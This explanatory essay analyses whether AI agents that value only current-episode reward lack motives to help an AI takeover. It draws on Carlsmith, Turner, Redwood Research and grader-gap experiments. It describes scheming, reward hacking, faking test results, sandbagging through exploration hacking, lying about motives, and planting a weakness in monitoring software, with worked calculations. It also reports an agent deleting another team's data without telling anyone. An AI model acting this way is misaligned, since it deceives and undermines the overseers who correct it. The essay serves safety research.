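# Why AI agents that seek only current-episode reward are argued to lack takeover motives

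## Reward, episodes and agents that want reward

Some AI safety researchers argue that an AI agent that values only current-episode reward would have no motive to help AI systems disempower humanity, because power gained after the episode ends would not increase that reward. Does this argument hold, and how much could a developer rely on it?

Reward and episode are terms from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task. Suppose a company wants a language model to repair software. It gives the model a faulty program and lets it open files, edit lines, run commands and submit a fix. A second program, the grader, tests the fix and returns a number called the reward, say 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, so that actions from high-scoring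 attempts become more likely in similar situations and actions from low-scoring attempts less likely.

In the simplest version of the method, an algorithm called REINFORCE, the change to the weights θ after one attempt is

Δθ = α (R − b) Σₜ ∇θ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the model gave to its action aₜ in situation sₜ at step t. The sum is the direction of change in the weights that would make the whole attempt more probable. R is the reward, b is a baseline (often the average score on such tasks) and α sets the size of the step. If one attempt in four passes the tests, b is 0.25. R − b is then 0.75 for the successful attempt, which the update makes more probable, and −0.25 for each failure, which it makes less probable. R enters the formula only as a multiplier on the update, so the model need not observe it during the repair.

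Developers train on many instances, which are running copies of the model that share the same weights. They pool the scores into one update and start the next batch from the new weights. An episode is roughly one attempt, from the first action to the final score. In *Scheming AIs*, a long report on whether advanced AI systems will fake good behaviour in training, Carlsmith (2023) defines it more carefully as the stretch of time that training actually pressures the model to optimise over, which may differ from a single task.

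### Why reward need not become the goal

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a model that learns from reward does not necessarily want reward. Turner defines an agent that wants reward as one that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. The repair agent would meet that definition if it reliably tricked the grader into printing a 1 rather than making a real fix that the grader would wrongly mark 0.

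Turner's case is based on the update strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If a person presses a reward button each time an agent puts rubbish in a bin, the update strengthens the computations the agent used to spot, grab and carry the rubbish. Suppose the agent later learns what the button does. Pressing it would make the agent more inclined to press it again, but nothing in the agent's history gives it a reason to want that. An agent that cares about tidying even has a reason not to press the button, since doing so would turn it into an agent that no longer tidies.

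Turner disputes the usual reply that developers who select for high reward will get agents that aim at it. Evolution selected for reproductive fitness, Turner points out, but did not produce people who aim at reproductive fitness. Selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only when a bin is full, selection cannot favour a desire for reward over a desire for full bins. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but they assume an agent that explores every option, and an agent that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself.

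The hypothesis is harder to dismiss for language models than for the rubbish collector. A language model has read about reinforcement learning, graders and reward-chasing AI systems before its own reinforcement learning begins, so a thought such as "what will the grader check?" can occur in its earliest attempts. On Turner's own account, the update will strengthen that thought if it helps. Turner said in 2022 that the effect of such pretraining still needed analysis, and granted that a broad mix of tasks might favour reward-directed thinking, because it helps on all of them while task-specific habits help only on some.

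Graders also make mistakes. For example, a test suite that misses a bug gives full reward to a bad fix. When the grader's verdict differs from what the developer intended, an agent that follows the grader outscores one that follows the intention. Turner's reply depends on reward and the intended result occurring together, so it fails in these cases, and training favours the agent that follows the grader. When the verdict matches the intention, both agents submit the same work, and Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, point out that training then has no way to penalise the agent with the wrong reason. Turner's argument shows that learning by reward doesn't imply wanting reward, but a reward-seeking agent remains one of several things that training might produce.

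### Four motives behind the same score

Carlsmith's report sorts these possible products by motive. Picture four repair agents, all with excellent scores.

One kind of agent wants what the developer wanted, which is working software. Carlsmith calls such a model a training saint. Another kind has a misgeneralised goal, meaning it wants something that merely went along with reward during training. In one experiment, an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run to the right. A repair agent might similarly come to want short programs if short fixes tended to pass. Neither kind of agent needs to think about reward to do its work.

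The on-episode reward-seeker does think of it. This agent understands how its training works and values the score of the current episode for its own sake. It repairs the program because the grader pays for repairs, and it would accept a false pass just as readily. (An agent could also value reward for every instance that shares its weights, or reward in later episodes; such a beyond-episode reward-seeker is a different case.)

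A schemer also seeks reward, but as a means to something it wants beyond the episode. It performs well in training to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. Carlsmith calls both schemers and on-episode reward-seekers "training-gamers", since both knowingly optimise for reward. The two may behave identically in ordinary training.

A schemer would want power because resources and freedom from interference help with almost any large-scale, long-term goal. Suppose the repair agent really wants as much of the world's software as possible to follow its favourite style for the next hundred years. Controlling many computers would help, and so would stopping humans from retraining it or switching it off. Both would still help if its goal concerned scientific discovery or animal welfare instead. An agent that only wants one program fixed within the hour has much less use for a data centre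 next year.

Carlsmith's case for worry is that, if scoring well in training is a good route to power, a very wide variety of goals would lead a model to scheme, whereas the other goals that produce good scores are much more specific. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model somewhat above human level that understands its situation and is trained by ordinary methods on long real-world tasks. The report also gives reasons for doubt, including that training may keep changing a schemer's goals however well it scores, and that the extra reasoning about power may reduce its performance.

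An on-episode reward-seeker by definition wants only reward within its current episode, but it could still be harmful. Carlsmith notes that such a model could fake good behaviour, or even try to escape human control, if doing so raised its score, and that a long episode makes this more of a concern.

### Evidence that current models pursue their score

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the scoring rather than doing the task, and models certainly do it. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, records how often 20 models cheat. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes tests in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that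 undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB item that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
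| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The rates for Claude and Grok come from a news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which also gives the Gemini 3.8 Flash figure.

A model's cheating rate is a poor guide to its motives. A model can cheat out of narrow habit, for example by marking difficult tests to be skipped, without considering the grader. Conversely, a model that cares only about its score will behave well if it expects graders to punish cheating. The 0.8% rate at the top of the table is equally consistent with an honest model and a careful reward-seeker.

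Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, tried to identify the motive. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it forms a picture of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This definition covers more than on-episode reward-seekers. They measure reward-seeking by changing those beliefs and checking whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

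Telling a model in its prompt what the grader likes works badly, because a capable model may think the statement is a test. In one transcript, a model sided with the user because it expected graders to reward it for doing so. The researchers therefore instilled each belief by training the model further on about 4,600 invented memos, news articles and academic papers that treat the belief as fact. These documents describe what the grader rewards but never show a model acting on it, so imitation cannot explain a change in behaviour.

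One planted belief is still not enough. Python programmers can build a list with a compact expression called a list comprehension or with an explicit loop, and the choice is a matter of taste. If a model learns that the grader likes comprehensions and starts to write them, it may be pleasing the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. So the researchers planted two opposed beliefs at once. In one copy of the model the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and in a second copy the preferences are the other way round. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, define the result as

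grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

where f is the feature (here, comprehensions), G is the grader and D is the rival authority. The first term is how often the model uses f when the grader wants it and the rival does not. The second is how often it uses f when the rival wants it and the grader does not. A model that ignores both scores zero, one that always obeys the grader scores 100 percentage points, and one that always obeys the rival scores minus 100. For averages over many tasks the researchers first convert each rate p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a rate near 100% has little room to rise. On that scale a move from 90% to 99% counts as 2.4, and a move from 50% to 59% as 0.36.

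As a check, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, each to please a single authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. It did less well with the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on the other three sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version and to the original model's existing lean towards the grader.

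The next experiment used four snapshots from a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, taken before any safety training. Each snapshot was fine-tuned into 36 copies, covering three style choices, every pairing of four authorities (one an invented EU law, used as a control) and both directions. Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early snapshots to the late ones, whichever authority the grader was paired with. Gaps for pairs without the grader changed comparatively little, which is evidence against the idea that later snapshots merely absorb documents better. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

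The same method gave a starker result when applied to honesty instead of style. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it cannot finish its coding task without it. An early snapshot broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 24% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%. The late snapshot had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so the main effect of the planted beliefs was to make it usually keep its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

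Training that rewards cheating also widens the gap. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had independently trained two models on coding tasks, which they learned to beat by editing the test files. The average grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, against 33 in the original. In the trained version of Kimi K2.5, which Redwood thought had learned to cheat less thoroughly, the gap was 15 points, against 2 in the original. A narrow habit of editing test files is unlikely to explain these results, because the planted documents never mentioned the tricks the models had learned.

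Language models, unlike Turner's rubbish collector, often think about graders. Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 snapshots reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts on tasks designed to bring this out. When a prompt asked for a random odd number but included a stray note that a grader rewarded even ones, a late snapshot answered 4. They also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned grading.

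This evidence makes the hypothesis that a model pursues its score a good deal more than speculation, though the upward trend comes from one training run of one older model, on mostly short programming tasks. The grader gap does not distinguish an on-episode reward-seeker from a schemer. Højmark and colleagues state that their definition covers both a model that values approval as an end and a model that wants it in order to avoid modification or gain influence later, and both would write their lists the way the grader prefers. The gap also does not show how far ahead a model looks. Choosing between a loop and a comprehension offers no chance to give up reward now for more later, so a model that cares only about this score and a model that cares about every score it will receive next year would write the same code.

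## The argument that power after the episode is worth nothing to the agent

A model that cares about next year's scores could use power gained next year to protect or raise them, but a model that cares only about its present score would have no use for that power. Carlsmith therefore argues that an on-episode reward-seeker has no incentive to join or support an effort to disempower humans unless the effort benefits it before the episode ends.

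Carlsmith imagines a world where no AI system can take over, or seize control of the process that assigns reward, for at least six months. An on-episode reward-seeker whose episode is shorter than that has no reason to work towards either event. If it had evidence that other AI systems were planning a takeover, and showing humans that evidence would earn it more reward within its episode, it would have a reason to do so. A schemer in the same world would want the takeover from the outset and plan for it, however long it had to wait.

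The example fits the period that concerns Carlsmith most, a possibly short stage when AI systems are too weak to overpower humans but strong enough to do a great deal of research on making later systems safe. A schemer would have a reason to sabotage that research in preparation for a takeover, but if Carlsmith is right, an on-episode reward-seeker would not have that reason.

### Six premises

Carlsmith gives the argument in a few sentences and leaves some of its assumptions unstated. In full, it needs six premises:

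1. The agent values only the reward of its current episode.
2. The episode ends before a takeover could pay.
3. The agent cannot gain by seizing the reward process within the episode.
4. The agent does not care about its copies or its later episodes.
5. Nobody can pay the agent, in the one thing it values, to help a takeover.
6. The agent's motive stays as it is.

If all six hold, the agent has no motive to help AI systems disempower humans.

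Carlsmith points out in a later essay that a takeover helps an agent only if it has time both to gain power and to use it. An AI with ten minutes left on a coding task might do better with a large number of stolen processors, but it may not have time to steal them. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* gives the example of an AI that must fetch coffee within five minutes. If it cannot take over the world in that time, a takeover doesn't help it fetch the coffee. A reward-seeker would need very little time to use its power, because once it controlled the grader it could record a perfect score in a moment. Nearly all the protection therefore comes from the time it takes to gain power.

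The argument needs the premise about seizing the reward process because an agent could control its grader without controlling the world. Carlsmith's example avoids this problem by assuming the agent can do neither for six months. That is generous, since breaking into one scoring program should be much easier than overpowering humanity.

Indifference to copies needs to be stated separately from the claim that the agent values only its current reward, because an agent can have a broad idea of which rewards count as its own, as beyond-episode reward-seekers do. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* treats these agents as essentially schemers, because their instances would probably cooperate to start a takeover. Carlsmith likewise classes a model that wants to maximise its reward over all time as a schemer if it performs well in training to gain power later.

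The argument needs the payment premise because anyone who can change the agent's score during the episode can offer it something it wants. An AI might also suspect that it is living in a simulation run by AI systems that have already taken over, and that they will reward it at once for helping a takeover. Carlsmith sets this possibility aside as highly speculative.

The last premise matters because six months is much longer than most episodes. About 550 eight-hour episodes, run one after another, would fit into it. The developer may retrain the model many times in that period, and the model's motives may have changed by the end.

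### The calculation, for a reward-seeker and for a schemer

An on-episode reward-seeker chooses the action that gives the highest value of

U = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, H is the last step of the episode, and E is the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. For the agent that repairs software, every term is zero except the last, when the grader returns its score. Nothing that happens after step H appears in the sum. An act whose benefits all come after H therefore changes the agent's utility by

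ΔU = −C

where C is the expected reward that the act costs during the episode. C may be zero, but it can't be negative, because an act with a negative cost would bring a benefit before H.

Suppose the repair agent has an eight-hour episode in which it must improve the software that an AI company uses to monitor its models. A takeover is possible in six months, and a hidden weakness in the monitoring software would make it slightly more likely to succeed. Planting the weakness would take 2% of the agent's effort, or about ten minutes, and would lower its expected score from 0.90 to 0.88. For an on-episode reward-seeker, ΔU is 0.88 − 0.90 = −0.02, so it does not plant the weakness.

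A schemer would also count the takeover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful takeover is worth 1,000 to the schemer and a full score is worth 1, because good scores help keep it in use and unmodified. The hidden weakness raises the chance of a successful takeover from 10% to 10.01%, which gains the schemer 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.10. Planting it loses 0.02, so the schemer plants the weakness for a net gain of 0.08.

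The schemer also risks getting caught. If discovery would end its hopes of a takeover, it would lose a 10% chance of something worth 1,000, or an expected 100 units. A discovery risk of just 1 in 1,250 would then cancel the gain of 0.08. This supports the caution in Carlsmith's report that schemers may avoid all misbehaviour until they are extremely confident of success, because humans who caught one could use it as a warning to others and study how it came about. A schemer this careful would behave much like an on-episode reward-seeker until its opportunity came.

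The reward-seeker's loss of 0.02 does not depend on any of the schemer's numbers. It would be the same even if the takeover were worth a million or the hidden weakness made success certain. Discovery after the episode doesn't change the loss either. If the company found the weakness the next morning and deleted the model, the agent would lose nothing it values.

So only the small loss of score within the episode keeps the reward-seeker from planting the weakness. If it finished its work early and had ten minutes to spare, C would be zero and it would be indifferent. The argument shows only that the agent has no motive to help a takeover, not that it has a motive to refuse. An indifferent agent might respond to a very small bribe, which is why the payment premise matters so much.

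The argument also requires the agent to give events after the episode no weight, not just less weight. Reinforcement learning often uses discounting, which multiplies each later reward by a factor slightly below 1 for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.999 per hour, a reward six months (4,380 hours) away keeps about 1.25% of its value. The hidden weakness would then be worth 0.10 × 0.0125, or about 0.001, and the agent would still decline to plant it. But if the takeover were worth 100,000 instead of 1,000, the weakness would be worth about 0.125 and the agent would plant it. An agent that gives no weight to anything after H would not plant it, however large the prize.

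### What the agent would have no reason to do

Early undermining means harming safety work now so that a takeover is easier later. The hidden weakness is one example. Carlsmith also mentions writing safety research that will fail in ways that help a takeover, and manipulating public debate. The benefits of all these acts come only with the takeover, so for an on-episode reward-seeker the acts have only the cost C.

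In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Alex Mallen reaches a similar conclusion about most fitness-seekers, the wider family of agents that want to score well or be selected. Mallen makes exceptions for agents that someone manipulates into early undermining and agents that develop long-term ambitions while in use.

As Mallen notes in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an agent that mostly wants reward but gives slight weight to long-term power could still do a lot of early undermining, because some opportunities sacrifice almost no reward. As a rough illustration, suppose the agent in the example values its score plus w times everything the schemer hopes to gain from a takeover, so that w is 0 for the pure reward-seeker and 1 for the schemer. If it ignores the risk of discovery, it plants the weakness when 0.10w is greater than 0.02, which means w is above 0.2. If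 a clever method reduced the lost reward to 0.0002, a w of just over 0.002 would be enough. Developers who rely on this consequence of the argument therefore need evidence that the agent seeks almost nothing but current-episode reward, at least where sabotage loses it almost no reward.

The agent would also have no reason to sandbag, or perform badly on purpose, on tasks whose results humans can check. Carlsmith imagines asking a model to hack a particular computer and make a blue banana appear on its screen. The developers may not know how to do this, but they can check whether the model succeeded by looking at the screen.

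A model that wanted to hide its skill could fail every time, and training would not correct it. In the update rule given earlier, if every attempt scores 0, the average b is also 0, so R − b is 0 and the weights don't change. This way of resisting training is called exploration hacking. An on-episode reward-seeker would produce the banana if it could, because it would get less reward for failing, and any benefit of seeming weak would come after its episode. Its results on such tests would therefore be a better guide to what it can do than a schemer's.

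This consequence holds only where better performance earns more reward. If the grader rewards a model for seeming harmless, and failing to hack the computer seems harmless, an on-episode reward-seeker will fail on purpose. Carlsmith adds that the episode must be limited to the task. If the hacking test took place on Monday of a week-long episode, the agent might fail it to keep some access that would raise its score on Friday.

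The agent would have a reason to report other AI systems' plots if reporting earned it reward. Redwood Research expects that one reward-seeking instance would readily inform on another, since each cares only about its own score. This would help developers who use one copy of a model to monitor another. Suppose the monitor scores 1 if the developers agree with its verdict and 0 otherwise. When it sees a real attack, it will report it if it thinks the developers are more likely than not to recognise the attack. Redwood Research therefore expects such monitors to be reliable until attacks become too subtle for developers to identify even with careful inspection, or until the attacking copy can persuade the monitor not to report it.

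By the same reasoning, the agent will not report the plot without a reward for doing so. If writing a report takes ten minutes and lowers the agent's expected score from 0.90 to 0.88, it will not write one, even if it knows that the plot will succeed. To get reports, developers have to reward them within the episode, and the agent has to believe that it will receive the reward.

### What the agent might still do

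Under this argument, the agent may still misbehave to raise its current score. Suppose the repair agent could add code that recognises the tests and fakes their results. This would raise its expected score from 0.90 to 0.97 if nobody noticed before the episode ended, and reduce it to 0 if somebody did. The agent will cheat if it thinks the chance of being discovered in time is below about 7%, since 0.93 × 0.97 is roughly 0.90. An audit the next day, after the episode has ended, has no effect on this decision.

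The agent may also lie about its motives. Carlsmith borrows an example from the journalist Kelsey Piper, in which someone asks a model whether it wants to help humans. The model could cheerfully say yes, or it could give a rambling answer admitting that it wants various things, some of which would not help humans, and that it cannot put all of its reasons into words. A human reviewer would probably rate the cheerful answer higher, so a model that wants a high rating will give it, even if the other answer is closer to the truth. Carlsmith notes that hiding its motives also helps the agent if humans would otherwise shut it down or modify it partway through the episode.

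The agent could also interfere with the scoring itself. Redwood Research describes an agent that finds a bug that lets it overwrite the reward used in training. Such an agent would use the bug even if its work still failed the tests. Whether seizing more control of the reward process would be worth the risk depends on what the agent could gain and how quickly.

The agent could also contribute to a disaster without intending to. Carlsmith compares two programmers whose boss doesn't understand software. One writes programs that impress the boss but are full of faults, and the other writes programs that secretly embezzle money from the company. The boss may miss both problems. In safety research, an on-episode reward-seeker resembles the first programmer, whereas a schemer might act like both.

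Careless faults are less likely than deliberate ones to combine in a way that helps a takeover. But if a company relies on AI systems for its safety research, work that only looks good could leave it unprepared for the more dangerous systems that come next. Redwood Research calls such output Potemkin work and considers it plausibly the main way fitness-seekers could lead to human disempowerment. This risk remains even if power after the episode is worthless to the agent.

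### Modest wants and lack of ability

Two other reasons for thinking an agent safe are easy to mistake for this one. An agent might want so little that a takeover would hardly benefit it, or it might be unable to carry out a takeover. Carlsmith's later essay gives a way to tell them apart, by comparing an AI's best plan for seizing power with its best alternative. In a simplified form, the AI will try to seize power if

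p × V(success) + (1 − p) × V(failure) > V(alternative)

where p is its chance of success and each V is the value it places on how things turn out.

In the eight-hour example, the alternative, doing the job properly, is worth 0.90. The plan to seize power gives the agent an expected score of 0.88 whether or not the takeover succeeds six months later. The left side is therefore 0.88p + 0.88(1 − p), which equals 0.88 for every value of p, so the agent would reject the plan even if success were certain. By contrast, an agent that lacks ability rejects the plan because p is small. An agent with modest wants rejects it because V(alternative) is already close to the best the agent could hope for, so success would add little.

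| Reason for safety | What keeps the agent from seizing power | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| The episode ends first | Success and failure are worth the same to the agent | A takeover can pay within the episode |
| Modest wants | The alternative is already nearly as good as success | The agent has a cheap and safe way to gain the little that is missing |
| Lack of ability | The chance of success is tiny | The agent or its allies become more capable |

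Carlsmith's 2023 report discusses short horizons and modest wants together because one tends to lead to the other. An AI that must make between three and five paperclips before five o'clock today can get more than 99% of what it wants without a destructive grab for power, unlike an AI that must make as many paperclips as possible across all of space and time.

But an agent can care only about the current episode without having modest goals, and the reverse is also possible. An agent with no upper limit on its reward could want as much as it can get in eight hours, but a takeover six months away would still be useless to it because the episode would be over. Conversely, Carlsmith describes a model whose only goal is to make sure that nobody ever edits a certain number in a database. That goal is modest, but the model could use power to protect the number indefinitely. Carlsmith does not count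 such a model as an on-episode reward-seeker, though it might have earned exactly the same scores in training.

Modest wants and short time horizons require different things of developers. They can make an agent with modest wants safer by giving it most of what it wants. If an agent cares only about its current episode, they don't need to offer it anything to keep it out of a distant takeover, but they do need to know when the episode ends. Redwood Research's account of fitness-seekers also treats their lack of ambition separately from their selfishness and short time horizons.

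Lack of ability is a fact about the agent's situation rather than its wants. Developers can test for it and help preserve it with security and monitoring. They learn little from these tests about the agent's time horizon, because an agent at any level of ability may care about only the next hour or about the next century.

Ability affects the argument indirectly, because more capable systems could take over faster. Suppose improvements in AI cut the time needed for a takeover from six months to six weeks. An agent with an eight-hour episode would still gain nothing from a takeover. An agent with a three-month episode would have gained nothing before the improvements but could gain afterwards, even though its motive had not changed. The argument is therefore most reliable for short episodes, and developers who train agents on longer projects have to check again whether a takeover could increase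 reward before the episode ends.

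## What counts as an episode and how long it lasts

A developer has to know when an agent's episode ends to check whether a takeover could earn the agent reward before then. The developer seems to set this in the training software, by choosing where each attempt starts and stops and calling that stretch an episode. Carlsmith calls this the intuitive episode, which might be a game of chess, a conversation with a user or one program to repair.

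The argument about takeover depends instead on what Carlsmith calls the incentivized episode, the period after an action whose consequences training directly pushes the model to care about. A consequence falls inside it only if it actually happens and then affects an update to the weights. Suppose a company trains a model from 1 January to 1 July. No update can reflect anything that happens after 1 July, so the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months. It will be much shorter if the developer scores every task within an hour and nothing done in one task affects the next.

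The period a developer calls an episode is often the same as the period over which training pushes the model to get results. In chess, for example, the developer records the result of each game and clears the board, and nothing carries over to the next game. But calling a period an episode doesn't stop it from affecting what comes after. Carlsmith gives the example of the first stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Someone could call each prediction an episode, but the model's computation at one token also feeds into its predictions of later ones, so training strengthens computation that only becomes useful later. A developer who relied on the label would wrongly conclude that nothing pushed the model to prepare for later tokens.

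A short incentivized episode doesn't guarantee short-term goals either. Carlsmith accepts that a long-term goal might earn more reward than a short-term one even when every training update depends only on short-term results, perhaps because the long-term goal is simpler and leaves the model more capacity for the task. For an on-episode reward-seeker, though, the length of the incentivized episode determines how far ahead its goal extends.

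### A short-sighted learner that looked ahead

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether a learner designed to care only about the present would do so. Their agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which its reward each round depended on whether it cooperated or defected in that round and in the previous one.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
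|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more in the current round, whatever the agent did last time, but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers treated each round as a complete episode and set the discount factor to 0, which removes all later rewards from the update. An agent that seeks only current-round reward should defect.

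With the REINFORCE algorithm described earlier, the agent did learn to defect. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly overwrites the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. They did not change the rewards or the discount factor. When the population was large and copying was frequent, agents often learned to cooperate.

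Population-based training can produce cooperation partly because its copying step can select for reward over a longer period than the updates inside it. Replacing that step with a second REINFORCE learner that maximised total reward over several rounds also produced cooperation. But population-based training produced some cooperation even when it compared agents after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest this is because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so its latest score tends to be higher than a habitual defector's.

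A similar correlation can mislead a learner that has no copying step. Q-learning estimates the reward from each move and usually picks the move with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues used a version that averages past rewards and makes a random move one time in ten. In 10 of 30 runs, it ended up cooperating most of the time.

Cooperation can last because of how the rewards are structured. An agent that has been cooperating earns 0.5 for its first defection, so defection looks good and the agent switches. Each further defection earns −0.5, so the average reward for defecting falls until cooperation looks better again. In the cooperative runs, both averages stayed near −0.07. To get this result, the researchers had to give the agent an invented memory of a bad defection and start it in a cooperative state. Without such a start, it always learned to defect.

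They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the agents through separate copies of the game so that each inherits another agent's last move. Cooperating then helps a rival, and cooperation fell close to the level seen without population-based training, although it still reached 20% in some runs with small populations. Context swapping did not work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made users' interests change faster.

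Each REINFORCE agent in the game had a single adjustable number, so the experiment is weak evidence about what a large language model would come to want. But it shows that a developer can call each round an episode, set the discount factor to 0 and still train for reward in later rounds through another part of the process. AI companies also have outer loops, since researchers keep the training methods that produce the best models. Carlsmith expects this selection to be much weaker than the training updates and thinks it is safe to ignore when judging how likely scheming is.

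### What makes the horizon longer

Long tasks are the most obvious cause of long episodes. If a developer gives a month-long project one score at the end, the score depends on everything the agent did during the month, so an agent that wants the score has a month to influence it. Developers who want agents that can run long projects have good reason to train them this way.

It is hard to tell from one score which of several thousand actions helped. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents for long tasks, also covers attempts to score the intermediate steps. In one comparison on mathematics problems, scoring each reasoning step worked much better than scoring only the final answer, but it took 800,000 human labels. Frequent scores make learning easier but don't necessarily shorten the horizon. If the update for an early step adds up the scores of all later steps, training still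 rewards early actions that raise later scores.

**Online training.** A developer who keeps training a model on its real use after release may remove the end of the episode altogether. Suppose the repair agent works for one company, does a new job every hour and keeps its notes and files from job to job. The developer scores each job on the hour. Many training algorithms also learn a value estimate V(s), a prediction of how much reward is still to come from situation s. They then base the update for the action at step t on

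δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is the score of the current job, γ is the discount factor and V(sₜ₊₁) is the value of the agent's situation after the job. If V covers later jobs, an action that puts the agent in a better position for next week earns credit today. With a γ of 0.999 per hour, a reward 30 days away keeps about 49% of its value. This training treats the whole deployment as one task, even if the developer thinks of each job as an episode.

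Redwood Research regards the length an agent ascribes to its episode as a key question for takeover risk. An agent that receives its reward after building one training environment probably can't disempower humans first. An agent that regards its entire deployment as a single episode might have time. In the example, the developer could restore the one-hour limit by setting the value of whatever follows a job to 0 and clearing the agent's notes. (An agent in use may also receive no reward at all, and what it would then pursue is a separate problem.)

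**Later editing.** Some results take months to appear. A developer who doesn't want to hold up training could give each task a provisional score within the hour and correct it when better information arrives. In the REINFORCE rule, replacing a score R with a new score R′ amounts to a further update of

Δθ = α (R′ − R) Σₜ ∇θ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Suppose a repair scored 0.9, and an audit three months later finds that it leaked customer data. The developer lowers the score to 0, so R′ − R is −0.9 and the correction makes the actions in that repair less likely. In practice the correction is only approximate, because the model's weights will have changed since the repair. The developer could get much the same effect by leaving the recorded score alone and training the model again on the same actions with a negative score. Either way, the repair took an hour but its incentivized episode lasted at least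 three months. A developer who wants a model to plan far ahead has a reason to keep making such corrections for as long as useful information arrives.

An on-episode reward-seeker that cares about the final version of its score would then want to influence every correction. If there is no closing date for corrections, its score could always be changed. The extreme case is the model described earlier, which wants nobody ever to edit a number in a database. Carlsmith warns developers that editing rewards after the event could accidentally extend the episode in this way.

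Whether a model would respond like this depends on what it learned to value. A model trained with corrections might come to care about the harm they punish, such as leaked data, rather than the database. But that model is not a reward-seeker, so it doesn't help the argument about reward-seekers. The exact notion of reward matters more. An agent that values the number stored in the database still has something to protect after the last update, while an agent that values the score used in an update does not.

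A closing date therefore helps with the agent that cares about the score used in updates, but not with the one that cares about the stored number. If the developer commits to changing no score after 30 days, no update will reflect anything that happens later, but the second agent could still fear that someone will break the commitment.

The incentivized episode runs on calendar time, but Carlsmith points out that a model may more naturally measure time in tokens, steps in a simulated world or passes through its own network. An assistant might learn in training that it has 100 clicks to finish a task, which could take ten minutes, or a year if it has to wait for people to reply.

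Published experiments often set episode limits in tokens. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) trained small models with budgets of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, then tested some of them with 16,000. At 50 tokens a second, 8,000 tokens take less than three minutes. But if the model has to wait six months for an answer halfway through, the same 8,000 tokens span six months, and a takeover in the third month would fall within its task.

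Carlsmith thinks this mismatch makes models more likely to form goals that outlast the episode, because a goal that stays within the episode has to stay within some amount of calendar time. But the goal need not refer to time. A model could care whether its answer to a user is honest and not care about anything the answer causes. It would then have no interest in what happens next year, even if it had no concept of time.

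### What makes the horizon shorter

Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current one, regardless of when they occur. A single transcript can therefore contain several episodes. Suppose the repair agent finishes a job and the developer then asks it whether it cheated, with a separate reward for an honest confession. The confession is a new episode, although it appears in the same transcript a few seconds later. If the agent cares only about the confession's reward, it has no reason to protect the score for the repair. Conversely, if twenty transcripts contribute to one product and share one score, they form one episode.

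An agent's concern could be narrower still. In many forms of reinforcement learning, the update for an action at step t depends on its return,

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

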